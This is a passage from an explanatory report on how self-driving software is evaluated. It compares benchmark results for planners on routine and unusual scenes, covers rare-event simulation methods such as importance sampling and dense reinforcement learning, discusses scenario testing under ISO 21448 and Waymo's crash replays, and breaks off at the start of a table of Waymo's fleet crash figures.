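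Their method can also avoid the problem of categories. A developer can count a failure as new if no existing fix would have dealt with it, which is the definition that matters for finding and fixing failures. At one surprise per million miles, a fleet would collect 100 surprises in 100 million miles, about half the distance Waymo has already driven.

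## Benchmark experiments that compare routine and unusual scenes

Researchers can collect ordinary and unusual scenes in advance and run the same driving software on both, so they don't have to wait for a fleet to encounter unusual scenes on the road. A benchmark is such a collection with a fixed way of scoring the results.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the software receives the first part of a recorded drive and predicts the car's path over the next few seconds. The score usually depends on how far the predicted path is from the one the driver took. Nothing in the scene responds to the prediction, so a mistake doesn't affect the rest of the drive.

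In a closed-loop test, the software drives a simulated car. If the car drifts 20 cm to the left, the next decision starts from there. Other road users either repeat their recorded movements or react to the car, for example by braking when it pulls in front of them.

A planner can do well in open-loop tests, which compare its planned path with a human driver's, and badly in closed-loop tests, where it drives the simulated car, or the reverse. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports results from both tests on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. A small neural network that knew only the car's recent motion and the centreline of its route scored 86 out of 100 in the open-loop test but only 50 to 54 in the closed-loop tests, where its small errors could build up until the car left the road.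 A simple rule-based planner scored 42 open-loop and 92 to 93 closed-loop. Such a planner can lose open-loop points for a good choice, such as taking a different lane from the human driver.

### Predicting ordinary driving without cameras

Developers of end-to-end systems used to compare them mainly by running open-loop tests on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 scenes recorded mostly in Boston and Singapore. In 2023, two teams found that software could score very well on these tests without any information about the road.

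In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to predict a car's path over the next three seconds from 21 numbers. These covered the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The predictions were off by 0.29 m on average, compared with 0.37 m for the best full system, which used cameras. The command revealed part of the answer because it came from what the recorded car did next. But the full system also received it, and the network's error without it was still only 0.35 m.

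In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past positions as well and again got an error of 0.35 m. They found that 73.9 percent of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead. Blanking out all the cameras of VAD, a full driving system, hardly worsened its planned paths, but falsely setting its speed reading to 100 m/s made them absurd. VAD had apparently learned to extend the car's current motion and largely ignore the road.

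These results show that a few seconds of ordinary driving are easy to predict, but they don't show that the driving itself is easy. A car without cameras or other sensors can't stop for a red light, and Zhai and colleagues call their own network an "impractical toy". Its weakness is hard to detect from the average error because few moments in the data require a driver to react. Li and colleagues therefore also measured how often the predicted path crossed the edge of the road. Their network's path did so 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent for UniAD, a full system with a larger average error.

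### A rule-based planner that nearly matched human drivers

Closed-loop results are better evidence that routine driving is easy. Each nuPlan test lasts 15 seconds. The score is a weighted average of measures such as progress, comfort and keeping to the speed limit, multiplied by penalties. A collision that is the car's fault usually reduces the score to zero.

Dauner and colleagues began with a rule for following traffic that was more than twenty years old, the Intelligent Driver Model:

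- acceleration = a × [1 − (v ÷ v₀)^δ − (s* ÷ s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the desired gap, while a and δ are constants. Suppose a is 1 m/s², δ is 4, the target speed is 15 m/s and the desired gap is 15 m. A car doing 10 m/s with a gap of 30 m speeds up at 0.55 m/s². If the gap shrinks to 15 m, the car brakes gently at 0.2 m/s².

Their own planner, PDM-Closed, applied this rule at five target speeds and in three positions across the lane, which gave 15 possible paths. It simulated each path for four seconds, scored it for safety, progress and comfort, and picked the best. If even the best path led to a collision within two seconds, the car made an emergency stop. Boss had chosen its path in much the same way sixteen years earlier.

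On Val14, a set of 1,118 mostly ordinary nuPlan scenes, the old rule alone scored about 77, and the learned planners scored between 50 and 73. PDM-Closed scored 93 when the other road users repeated their recorded movements, and the human drivers' recorded paths scored 94. A version of PDM-Closed with a small learned addition beat 24 other entries to win the 2023 nuPlan challenge. The addition changed only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, which the simulator's controller did not use, so the rules alone determined how the car drove.

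The test was easier than real driving in some ways. The simulator gave every planner a detailed map and the exact position of every object, and PDM-Closed rated its paths with nearly the same formula the benchmark used for scoring. The simulated traffic was also crude. *nuPlan-R* (2025) reports that with more realistic traffic, rule-based planners scored lower and learned planners scored higher.

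Learned planners have since caught up on common scenes. In *DriveMLP* (2026), a small network scored 54 on Val14 after learning to imitate recorded drivers, and 90 after learning by trial and error in closed-loop simulation. Rules are no longer clearly better than learning for routine scenes, but the results still support the earlier finding that a fairly simple planner can handle them.

### The same planners in unusual scenes

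Marcel Hallgarten, who had worked on PDM-Closed, then led a team that tested how well it and other planners coped with rarer situations (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024, *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*). The team first looked for such situations in Val14, which turned out to be a poor test of them. PDM-Closed scored below 60 in 51 scenes, but in 28 of these the simulator was at fault, for example because it started the car off the road or let another car run a red light. In 13 more, the planner failed at something basic, such as moving off from a stop line. The other ten involved pedestrians or merging traffic, and limitations of the simulated road users probably contributed to those low scores too.

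The team therefore built a new benchmark, interPlan, by editing recorded nuPlan scenes. Some edits added traffic cones, crashed cars or pedestrians who step out near a bus stop, and others changed the destination so that the car had to change lanes. The benchmark had 80 scenes, ten of each of eight types. None of the planners had trained on edited scenes.

The planner PDM-Closed scored 92 on common scenes but only 42 on the unusual scenes in interPlan, which was still the highest interPlan score among the eight existing planners. GameFormer, a learned planner, fell from 75 to 11. Within interPlan, PDM-Closed scored 74 when edging round a parked vehicle, 18 in construction zones, 9 when overtaking through the oncoming lane and 0 at accident sites.

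Many of these low scores came from cars that got stuck rather than crashed, because a scene scores zero if the car never gets past the obstacle. In the 30 lane-change scenes, PDM-Closed never had a collision, but it also never reached the right lane because its designers had given it no way to change lanes. Getting stuck can also be dangerous.

Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, rebuilt PDM-Closed to test whether the scenes are hard or the planner was merely incomplete. Their planner, RAD, can change lanes, looks for a new route at every step, and may briefly break normal traffic rules if the way is blocked. It scored 72 on interPlan. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty is geometric, in that finding a path round something matters more than understanding the situation. Similarly, *AGENTS-LLM* (2025) reports a score of 52 for PDM-Closed, apparently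 after letting it move further from the centre of its lane.

RAD is good evidence that a few repairs can fix many different-looking failures. However, its designers knew which situations interPlan contained, and no one has a complete list of the situations a car will meet on real roads.

### Work zones filmed by ordinary drivers

A benchmark from June 2026 uses real unusual scenes instead of edited ones. For *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 4,244 scenes in three dimensions from dashboard-camera videos of work zones in 17 US cities. They named the collection ROADWork4D. They checked each reconstruction by replaying the human driver's path in the nuPlan simulator, and ran closed-loop tests on the 2,201 scenes in which that path scored above 90.

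Planners trained on ordinary nuPlan data did badly. Pluto, which combines learning with rules, came first with 57.5, followed by PDM-Closed with 53. Three purely learned planners scored between 18 and 33. One of them, Diffusion Planner, scored 24 and collided in 52 percent of the scenes. It scores 90 on Val14, according to *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026).

Removing all moving traffic from the work zones raised PDM-Closed's score only from 53 to 56. The main difficulty was therefore the temporary layout, especially where cones directed traffic out of its usual lane. Training on work zones helped a little. After training on scenes from all 17 cities, a planner called PlanTF improved from 18 to roughly match Diffusion Planner's 24.

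Some of the drop in scores from ordinary scenes comes from the test itself. It counted only the lanes near the human driver's route as drivable, which is stricter than the usual nuPlan rule. Under the usual rule, Pluto scored 69 and PDM-Closed 57. The reconstructions also contain errors and leave out traffic lights. The human drivers' paths still scored above 90, so these problems probably explain only part of the drop.

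### Large pretrained models on rare scenes

Developers hope that the broad general knowledge large language models learn from text and images will help with scenes that driving data rarely contain. The first results on interPlan were mixed. Hallgarten and colleagues asked language models to choose a manoeuvre, such as overtaking or waiting, and left the exact path to PDM-Closed. This combination scored 53 with a small Llama model and 40 with GPT-3.5, compared with 42 for PDM-Closed alone. The models often switched back and forth between overtaking and waiting until the car got stuck. When they had to plan the path themselves, they scored between 16 and 22.

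In 2026, Ghosh and colleagues built a planner around a newer language model, small enough to produce a plan about 20 times a second. On interPlan, it scored 40 by itself and 74 combined with RAD, which scored 72 alone, so nearly all of the combined score came from RAD's rules. The combination may be more useful in scenes where the car has to work out what people intend, but interPlan has few of those.

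*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that Waymo released for testing models that work directly from camera images. It contains 4,021 recordings of unusual situations, each 20 seconds long. In a trial of the selection method on 6.4 million miles of driving, automatic filters kept 0.1 percent of the miles, and human reviewers then kept about 30 percent of those. That is about one mile in 3,000, or four miles a year for somebody who drives 12,000. Most of these situations are probably still far more common than the one-in-a-million events that a large fleet also has to handle.

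The test is open-loop, but the scoring allows for more than one good path. For each scene, human raters marked three possible five-second paths out of 10, taking off two points for each serious fault, such as a near miss, and one for each minor fault, such as needless braking. A model's path earns the full mark of a rated path if it stays close enough. At normal speeds, that means within 1 m sideways and 4 m lengthways after three seconds, with wider limits after five. Outside these limits, the mark falls quickly. At three seconds, a path 1.2 m to the side of one marked 10 gets 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3. The lowest possible score for a scene is 4.

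Poutine, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, won Waymo's 2025 challenge and scored 7.99 (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025, *Poutine*). The other entries that Xu and colleagues describe scored between 7.5 and 7.8, including 7.54 for a lightweight one without a language model. A newer model that reasons in words before choosing a manoeuvre scored 7.74 (Jing, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent*). General vision-language models without driving training scored only 5.4 to 5.6 on Waymo's validation scenes, not far above the minimum.

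On the same validation scenes, an early version of Poutine scored 8.12, and the paths that the recorded cars took scored 8.13. These similar scores don't establish that Poutine performs as well as a human, because some of the recordings came from cars that were driving themselves. An average can also hide serious mistakes. A model that scores 8.5 in nine scenes out of ten and takes a disastrous path in the tenth still averages 8.05, because the disastrous path is scored as a 4. Since the test is open-loop, it can't show whether the model would recover from its own errors.

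Rowe and colleagues also trained a version only on ordinary driving in Japan, where people drive on the left. It scored 7.74 on Waymo's unusual American scenes. This suggests that ordinary driving teaches much of what these scenes require, since most of them need the car to go straight on, sometimes while braking or swerving. However, part of the improvement over an untrained model may come from learning to produce a sensible path. Adding Waymo's unusual scenes to the training raised the score by another 0.38, so rare examples helped too, even though they are scarce.

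### Whether the gap has narrowed

Only interPlan allows common and unusual scenes to be compared over time on the same scale. The table gives closed-loop scores with reactive traffic.

| Planner | Method | Common scenes (Val14) | Unusual scenes (interPlan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameFormer, tested in 2024 | learned | 75 | 11 |
| PDM-Closed, tested in 2024 | rules | 92 | 42 |
| Diffusion Planner, tested in 2026 | learned | 82 | 25 |
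| FlowDrive, tested in 2026 | learned | 85 | 37 |
| Mosaic, tested in 2026 | both | 94 | 54 |
| RAD, tested in 2026 | mainly rules | over 92 | 72 |

For the best planner on unusual scenes, the gap between its routine and unusual scores has shrunk from 50 points to between 20 and 28. Most other planners still lose 40 points or more on unusual scenes. Nobody knows how small the gap could get, because interPlan has no human score to compare with. Le Large and colleagues found that the original drivers' paths score only 15, since the obstacles weren't there when they drove through.

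The work-zone results suggest that part of the improvement is specific to interPlan. PDM-Closed again lost about 40 points on scenes its designers had never seen. RAD was not tested on the work-zone scenes, although that would be the obvious way to find out whether its new skills carry over. Waymo's dataset cannot be used to answer this question because it has no ordinary scenes for comparison. Waymo's *Challenges* page announces no formal contest for 2026, but researchers can still submit models to the leaderboard.

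None of the planners tested is commercial robotaxi software, which has far more training data and backup systems. The results are evidence of how hard unusual scenes are for driving software in general, but only weak evidence of how often a Waymo car gets them wrong.

### Why scores don't convert into crashes per mile

Every benchmark contains only situations that somebody thought to collect. Hallgarten's team chose eight types. Waymo's engineers sorted recordings into 11 categories, including one for anything that fitted nowhere else, but their filters relied on automatic object labels and could easily miss a scene if the labelling software missed a strange object in it. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) criticises another popular test, Test14-Hard, for choosing the scenes in which PDM-Closed did worst. Such a selection is not a fair sample of rare events, and it puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage.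 Abrecht and colleagues argue that some gap between the collected data and the real world will always remain, and that a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much as a frequent, milder one.

A scoring formula designed for normal driving can penalise the right response to an unusual scene. Ghosh and colleagues note that nuPlan deducts points for hard braking, close calls and crossing into an oncoming lane, even when cones direct the car there. The check that removed about half of their work zones may therefore have removed some of the most unusual ones along with the bad reconstructions.

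The number of scenes is also small. If a planner passes all ten of interPlan's construction scenes, the zero-failure formula shows only that it fails in less than about 26 percent of such scenes, provided the ten are a random sample. Passing all 2,201 work zones would lower that limit to about one in 730. At Waymo's 10,000 construction zones a day, a failure rate at that limit would still mean about 14 failures a day.

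To predict crashes, a developer would need to know two things about every kind of situation:

- crashes per mile = the sum, over all kinds, of encounters per mile × chance of a crash in each encounter

A benchmark gives at best a rough idea of how often a planner fails in the kinds of scene it includes. It usually doesn't measure how often those kinds occur on the road, because its designers choose how many scenes of each to include. Mosaic scores around 95 on the common nuPlan scenes, but it caused 16 collisions there in less than five hours of driving, or about one every 17 minutes. No real car with that record would be allowed on the road. However, the figure does not estimate Mosaic's crash rate in traffic, because the scenes are not a random sample of driving and some of the collisions may have been caused by the simulator. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open problem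 whether differences between planners in the work-zone test predict differences on the road.

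## Searching for rare failures on purpose: simulation and scenario tests

A simulation can estimate a crash rate if situations occur in it as often as they do on real roads. But dangerous situations are then just as rare, so the computer spends nearly all its time simulating uneventful driving. Engineers therefore make dangerous situations more common in the test and correct the estimated crash rate to account for this.

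### Importance sampling

Suppose a car has a one in a million chance of crashing on a short simulated trip. In plain simulation, a tester runs n random trips and divides the number of crashes by n. If p is the true chance of a crash, the standard error as a fraction of p is:

- relative standard error = √[(1 − p) ÷ (np)]

To bring this down to 10 percent, the tester needs about 100 million trips, which will include about 100 crashes.

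Importance sampling uses a different mix of trips. The tester makes dangerous events, such as another driver cutting in, more common than they are in real traffic, and gives each crash a weight to compensate:

- weight = chance of this trip in real traffic ÷ chance of this trip in the test

Suppose one trip in ten ends in a crash in the test, and each of these crashes is 100,000 times as likely there as in real traffic. Each crash then counts as 1/100,000 of a crash, so the estimate averages 0.1 ÷ 100,000, or one in a million, which is the true rate. Because all the weights are equal, the error formula still works with 0.1 in place of p, and about 900 trips are enough. Those trips include about 90 crashes, close to the 100 expected in 100 million ordinary trips.

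### Why many road users make this harder

In practice the weights are far from equal, because a trip's weight is the product of a separate ratio for each of the many choices other drivers make. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator in which the eight vehicles nearest the car each choose among 33 actions ten times a second. That allows about 1.4 trillion combinations in each tenth of a second, and ten seconds of traffic contain 800 choices.

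Small variations in the ratios compound. If a test alters all 800 choices and, among the trips that crash, each ratio varies independently by about 10 percent, the number of trips needed rises from 900 to about 2.9 million. At 15 percent, it rises to 54 billion, more than 500 times the number needed in plain simulation. The estimate then depends mostly on a few crashes with enormous weights, and the tester has to wait for them to turn up. Liu and Feng see this combination of rare events and many variables as the root of the whole safety problem.

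Importance sampling can also give a wrong estimate without warning, as Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. Suppose the speed of surrounding traffic follows a bell curve, and a car crashes if that speed is at least four standard deviations above average or at least three below. The true chance of a crash is about one in 720. If a tester knows only about the crashes in fast traffic and centres the test on speeds four standard deviations above average, the estimate settles at about one in 32,000, 44 times too low.

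The method is still right on average, but only because about one run in 800 billion would produce a slow-traffic crash, and that run would get a weight of around a billion. Without that run, the results look consistent and the tester has no reason to doubt them.

Arief and colleagues train a neural network to identify the situations in which the car crashes, deliberately including some in which it doesn't, so that the result is an upper limit on the risk. This relies on the assumption that a car that fails in one situation also fails in every more extreme one, which is plausible for vehicles cutting in closer and closer, but less so for software bugs.

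### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng and colleagues keep the weights under control by leaving most of the traffic unchanged. The simulated vehicles normally drive as recorded human drivers do. At certain moments, a neural network makes a selected vehicle more likely to do something dangerous. The ratio is 1 everywhere else, so it doesn't change the weight.

The network learns when to interfere by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles here because of the curse of rarity, so the team's "dense" version edits each run before the network learns from it:

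1. At every step, the software makes a cautious estimate of the chance of a crash within a short time, such as the next second.
2. It deletes the steps that pose no appreciable danger and joins up the rest as if they had followed one another directly. A run with no dangerous steps disappears entirely.
3. The network trains on what remains, so the reward at the end of a run reaches the decisions that mattered.

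In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in and forced the test car to brake. Another vehicle changed lanes 2.8 seconds later, and the test car crashed. The software deleted the 28 uneventful steps in between, which made it easier for the network to connect the cut-in with the crash.

Feng and colleagues first rewarded the network only for causing crashes. They edited its training data, removing 80.5 percent of the runs and 99.3 percent of the steps. The network learned to cause more crashes, in one case by having three vehicles box the car in. A network trained on the unedited data made no progress.

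To estimate a crash rate rather than just cause as many crashes as possible, the team rewarded the network for making the weighted estimate less variable. On a 400 m stretch of simulated two-lane highway, the test car then crashed about once in 310 runs, compared with once in 6.3 million in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the two methods gave matching crash rates and agreed on the types and severity of crashes.

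Plain simulation needed 190 million runs to estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent, with 90 percent confidence. Simulation with the trained traffic needed an average of 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. If all the crashes had carried equal weight, about 9,300 runs would have been enough, so the uneven weights increased the number of runs about tenfold.

The speed-up was about 940 times for 25 km trips, 2,400 times for a busy German roundabout, and more than 100,000 times on two test tracks. On the tracks, a real Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system, responded to virtual traffic on otherwise empty roads. The estimate reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Reaching that precision in 117 tests requires at least about one in five to end in a crash, so this car crashed easily under these test conditions.

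These experiments varied only the other vehicles and the shape of the road. Feng and colleagues suggest adding conditions such as weather, but that would require large amounts of data on how often those conditions occur. The team calls its estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match those from the ordinary simulated traffic. If that traffic is unrealistic, the faster method's estimates will be wrong too.

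### TeraSim and crashes that take two mistakes

The same University of Michigan group later built an open-source traffic simulator that covers more kinds of danger. In *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), each dangerous event has a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, when a simulated driver comes within 20 m of a vehicle going at least 5 m/s slower, the driver has a small chance of running into it. Pedestrians can cross against a red light, cyclists can swerve, and roadworks can close part or all of a road. The surrounding traffic reacts to these events.

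In one run, a vehicle cut in sharply ahead of a car controlled by Autoware. The car braked to a complete stop, then set off again very slowly after the other vehicle had driven away. The driver behind failed to react and hit it. Sun and colleagues mostly blame the other drivers but note that the car could have avoided stopping completely or pulled away faster. A fixed list of tests might well cover a sudden cut-in and an inattentive driver behind separately, but not in sequence.

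Over about 6,000 simulated runs, Autoware crashed about once every 240 miles, more than 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The simulator gave the software the exact position of everything, so detection failures cannot explain the crash rate.

### Scenario tests and the aim of ISO 21448

Car companies also rely heavily on scenario-based testing, in which engineers decide beforehand what the car will face. They first describe the situation in words, such as "another car cuts in". They then set ranges, perhaps a gap of 5 to 50 m and a speed difference of up to 10 m/s, and pick exact values for each test. They can run the test in a simulator, on a track or on a public road. Ten variables with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations, so nobody can run them all.

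ISO 21448 sets out what such testing should achieve. The standard covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is not good enough for the situation. For example, a working camera may still be unable to detect a pedestrian in low sun. The standard separates hazardous situations that developers know about from those they don't, and the aim is to shrink both groups until the remaining risk is acceptable.

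Known hazards call for a better design or limits on where the car may drive, followed by tests. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard recommends exploring real roads and testing fleets over long periods to find unknown hazards. Once a hazard is found, engineers can work on it.

The standard still requires mileage. Its worked example is an automatic emergency brake, which must not brake by mistake more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The distance the system must drive without such a mistake comes from the zero-failure formula, which also gives RAND's figure of 275 million miles for deaths.

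### The Michigan assessment

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), from the same Michigan group, combined scenario tests with weighted simulation in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. They wanted a test that outsiders could give to any self-driving car without access to its software. In October 2026 the group published a revised version in two parts. *Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, and *Part II* reports the results.

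The assessment begins with something like a driving test that covers 14 skills. For each skill, the team used recordings of human drivers to work out which situations are realistic and how hard a car would have to brake in them. They left out trivial and impossible cases and sampled the difficult ones most densely. The hardest cases require harder braking than 99 percent of the recorded drivers used. The car attempts each case three times and fails the skill if it collides in any attempt.

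Autoware passed six of the 14 skills in simulation. It coped with vehicles cutting in, a vehicle ahead, a vehicle drifting over from the next lane, pedestrians at crosswalks, a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane, and traffic lights. It was often overcautious, and overreacted to 81 percent of cut-ins. It failed the other eight:

| Skill | Cases | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
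| Responding to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Responding to an oncoming vehicle that strays into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Responding to a vehicle turning left | 99 | 56% |
| Responding to a vehicle joining a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Joining a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Responding to a vehicle turning right | 72 | 3% |
| Turning left across traffic | 91 | 3% |

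Most of these are everyday manoeuvres, which suggests that ordinary situations can cause trouble too. But Liu and colleagues chose demanding versions, so the percentages don't show how often Autoware would crash on an ordinary right turn. They also acknowledge that Autoware may not be as good as commercial systems such as Waymo's.

They justify testing basic skills partly by citing a study in which over 90 percent of self-driving car crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. That is a good reason to test ordinary driving, but it doesn't show that unusual conditions are less risky per mile, because most driving takes place in ordinary ones.

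For the other half of the assessment, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated version of Mcity, the university's test track, among TeraSim traffic. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. Part of the large apparent improvement on the earlier TeraSim result comes from using a higher human crash rate for comparison, 3.00 per million miles instead of the 1.86 assumed in the earlier paper.

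The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, very close to the real figure. This agreement is partly by design, because the team had adjusted how often the simulated drivers overlook a nearby vehicle or make other errors so that their crashes matched official records. It therefore doesn't show that these drivers would respond realistically to an unusual robot car.

The laps also exposed specific faults. Autoware sometimes froze in a small roundabout when another vehicle edged in, but only if the two were in a particular relative position. Arief and colleagues' assumption rules out this kind of fault, since a more extreme position would not have triggered it. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the team reported it. In another case, the car stopped in the middle of a left turn for a vehicle facing a red light, because the prediction software did not account for traffic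 lights.

On the real track, Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 on two of the 14 skills. The car was running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system. Low robotic platforms carried a dummy car and a dummy child into the Tesla's path. It passed all ten cases, but the test was meant only as a demonstration. Even a car that failed a quarter of such cases would pass ten in a row about 6 percent of the time.

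### Replaying fatal crashes

Waymo has tested its software in simulations of fatal crashes. For *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, gathered records of fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where the company was running a small robotaxi service. According to Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), they excluded crashes that its cars could not have been in, such as those outside the operational design domain. They then reconstructed the rest and replaced a human-driven vehicle with a simulated Waymo car.

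The simulations covered 72 crashes, 20 of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist, according to Claims Journal's *Alphabet’s Waymo Says Its Tech Would Avoid Fatal Human Crashes* (2021). Many of the crashes involved two vehicles, and the team tried the Waymo car in both roles, for a total of 91 simulations. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Waymo suggests its self driving cars could have prevented fatal crashes* reports that the Waymo car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash. When it had to respond to someone else's mistake, it avoided 82 percent of crashes and made another 10 percent less severe. It made no difference in the remaining 8 percent, where another vehicle hit it from behind.

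The 82 percent is better evidence than the perfect result. Any car that stops at red lights will avoid a crash that a driver caused by running one, but in the tests behind the 82 percent, the car had to deal with a danger that somebody else had created.

But the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had. The simulations can suggest how many of those deaths a Waymo car would have prevented, but not how many new crashes it would cause by making mistakes that people rarely make. For example, a car that detects floodwater and drives into it anyway would do just as well in this test as one that stops, unless one of the 72 crashes involved a flood. Waymo also ran the study itself, without an independent assessment.

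### Generated worlds

Waymo now generates test situations that nobody has recorded. Waymo (2026) describes a model built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that creates interactive three-dimensional scenes. The model can start from a real drive and then generate camera images and lidar readings as the simulated car moves. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant.

Most companies train such simulators only on their own driving data, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. Genie 3 learned from a huge and varied collection of videos, and Waymo then trained it further to produce matching lidar data. The resulting simulator can show snow on a road lined with palm trees, which no Waymo car has ever encountered.

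Simulated video can look realistic even when the vehicles in it move implausibly. In 2025, Sun and colleagues noted that vehicles in earlier video-generating simulators moved less plausibly the longer a run lasted. Newer models may do better, but this is difficult to check for the rarest events. To verify the lidar readings of a generated elephant, for example, engineers would need lidar readings of real elephants.

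Generated worlds are also better for finding failures than for measuring risk. Importance sampling requires an estimate of how likely each event is in real traffic, and nobody has a good one for events as rare as meeting an elephant on the road. A company that generates a thousand tornadoes may find a serious fault without learning anything about how often its cars crash.

Developers also have to decide which scenes to generate and what the car should do in each. The Decoder lists a flooded residential area among the scenes that Waymo's model can produce. The flood incident of April 2026 happened about two months after Waymo announced the model, but the company may never have trained or tested the car on a road like that one.

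### Why passing every scenario doesn't give a crash rate

In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Strigini and colleagues criticise the industry's reliance on scenario tests. Their main objection, which also applies to benchmarks, is that a car can pass every test on a list and still have an unknown crash rate, because the results don't include how often each situation occurs on the road or what is missing from the list.

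Suppose a car handles every situation on a test list but fails in one in 100 of the others. If the list covers 99 percent of the situations the car will meet, it fails once in 10,000 situations. If the list covers 99.99 percent, it fails once in a million, although its test results are the same.

Zhao and colleagues also question whether scenario tests are always the best way to find bugs. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60 percent of the bugs would each cause a failure only about once every 5,000 years. A test that mostly finds bugs like these can take up engineers' time without making the product much more reliable.

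They compare scenario tests with random driving mathematically, and neither always wins. Suppose engineers have 10,000 tests to spend on 100 types of situation, and a single bug causes a failure in 1 percent of the cases of one type. Scenario testing gives each type 100 tests, so it has a 63 percent chance of finding the bug, however common that type is on the road. With random driving, the chance depends on how often the type occurs:

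| Share of driving made up by the affected type | Failures caused by the bug | Chance that scenario tests find it | Chance that random driving finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 1 in a million situations | 63 percent | 1 percent |
| 20 percent | 1 in 500 situations | 63 percent | nearly 100 percent |

Scenario tests are much better than random driving at finding rare bugs, but random driving is better at finding bugs that do more damage. This is a reason to use both, as Boss's team did in 2007 with its playbook and unscripted traffic.

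Weighted simulation addresses part of the criticism. TeraSim estimates how often cut-ins happen and adjusts the crash rate accordingly, instead of treating a cut-in as just one item on a list. Zhao and colleagues themselves say that scenario tests can support a risk estimate if testers know how common each scenario and each version of it is. This works best for the behaviour of other drivers, which researchers can record in large quantities, and is much harder for new kinds of roadworks or strange objects.

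Another approach is to split the remaining risk into parts that are easier to measure. Betschinske and colleagues describe one version, which Annex C of ISO 21448 includes:

- failures per mile = triggering events per mile × chance of a failure in each event

Suppose a company wants to show with 95 percent confidence that its car fails to stop for a pedestrian less than once per 10 million miles. The car would have to drive 30 million miles without a failure, according to the zero-failure formula. Suppose also that such failures happen only when somebody steps out from behind a parked vehicle, and that road data show with 97.5 percent confidence that people step out this way at most once per 1,000 miles. The company then needs to show, again with 97.5 percent confidence, that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 such events. About 37,000 staged events without a failure would be enough,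 with no driving in between.

The saving disappears if the staged events are easier than the real ones, or if something else can also make the car fail to detect a pedestrian. The formula is therefore most useful for hazards that engineers already understand, and it can't quantify triggers that nobody has identified.

### When the simulator differs from the road

More simulation reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for an unrealistic simulator. If simulated drivers run red lights half as often as real ones, the estimated crash rate will be too low no matter how many simulations the tester adds. Liu and colleagues identify two main sources of the gap between simulation and reality: simulated sensor readings and simulated human behaviour. They avoided the sensor problem by giving Autoware the exact position of every object, so their crash rate doesn't account for errors its perception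 software might make.

Zhao and colleagues propose a way to check a simulator against real driving. In their hypothetical example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real situations, a rate of 3.4 percent, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25 percent. They require 95 percent confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points. The data support only 83 percent confidence, so the simulator fails. After engineers improve it, the simulated rate rises to 2.9 percent and the simulator narrowly passes.

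The check works in the example because near misses are fairly common. If a crash happens once in a million situations, 500 real situations will almost certainly include none, and a tolerance of two percentage points is 20,000 times the rate the tester wants to measure. A simulator can also produce the right number of near misses for the wrong reasons. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest that trust in a simulator should also depend on how good its physical models are and how well it was developed.

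Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of reducing the amount of road testing, including simulated mileage and scenario tests, and concluded that none could fully replace it. They rated simulated mileage at the lowest of three levels of readiness, although they admit that their ratings are subjective. ISO 21448 requires companies to keep monitoring their cars after release, partly to check whether the estimate of the remaining risk was right.

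## What the crash records of deployed fleets show

Crash records from real traffic include each situation as often as it occurs, and they provide the crashes-per-mile figure that benchmarks and simulations struggle to estimate. Only Waymo has both driven many miles without a human driver and published its mileage, so most of the evidence is about that company.

### Waymo's figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with its estimate of how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

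| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
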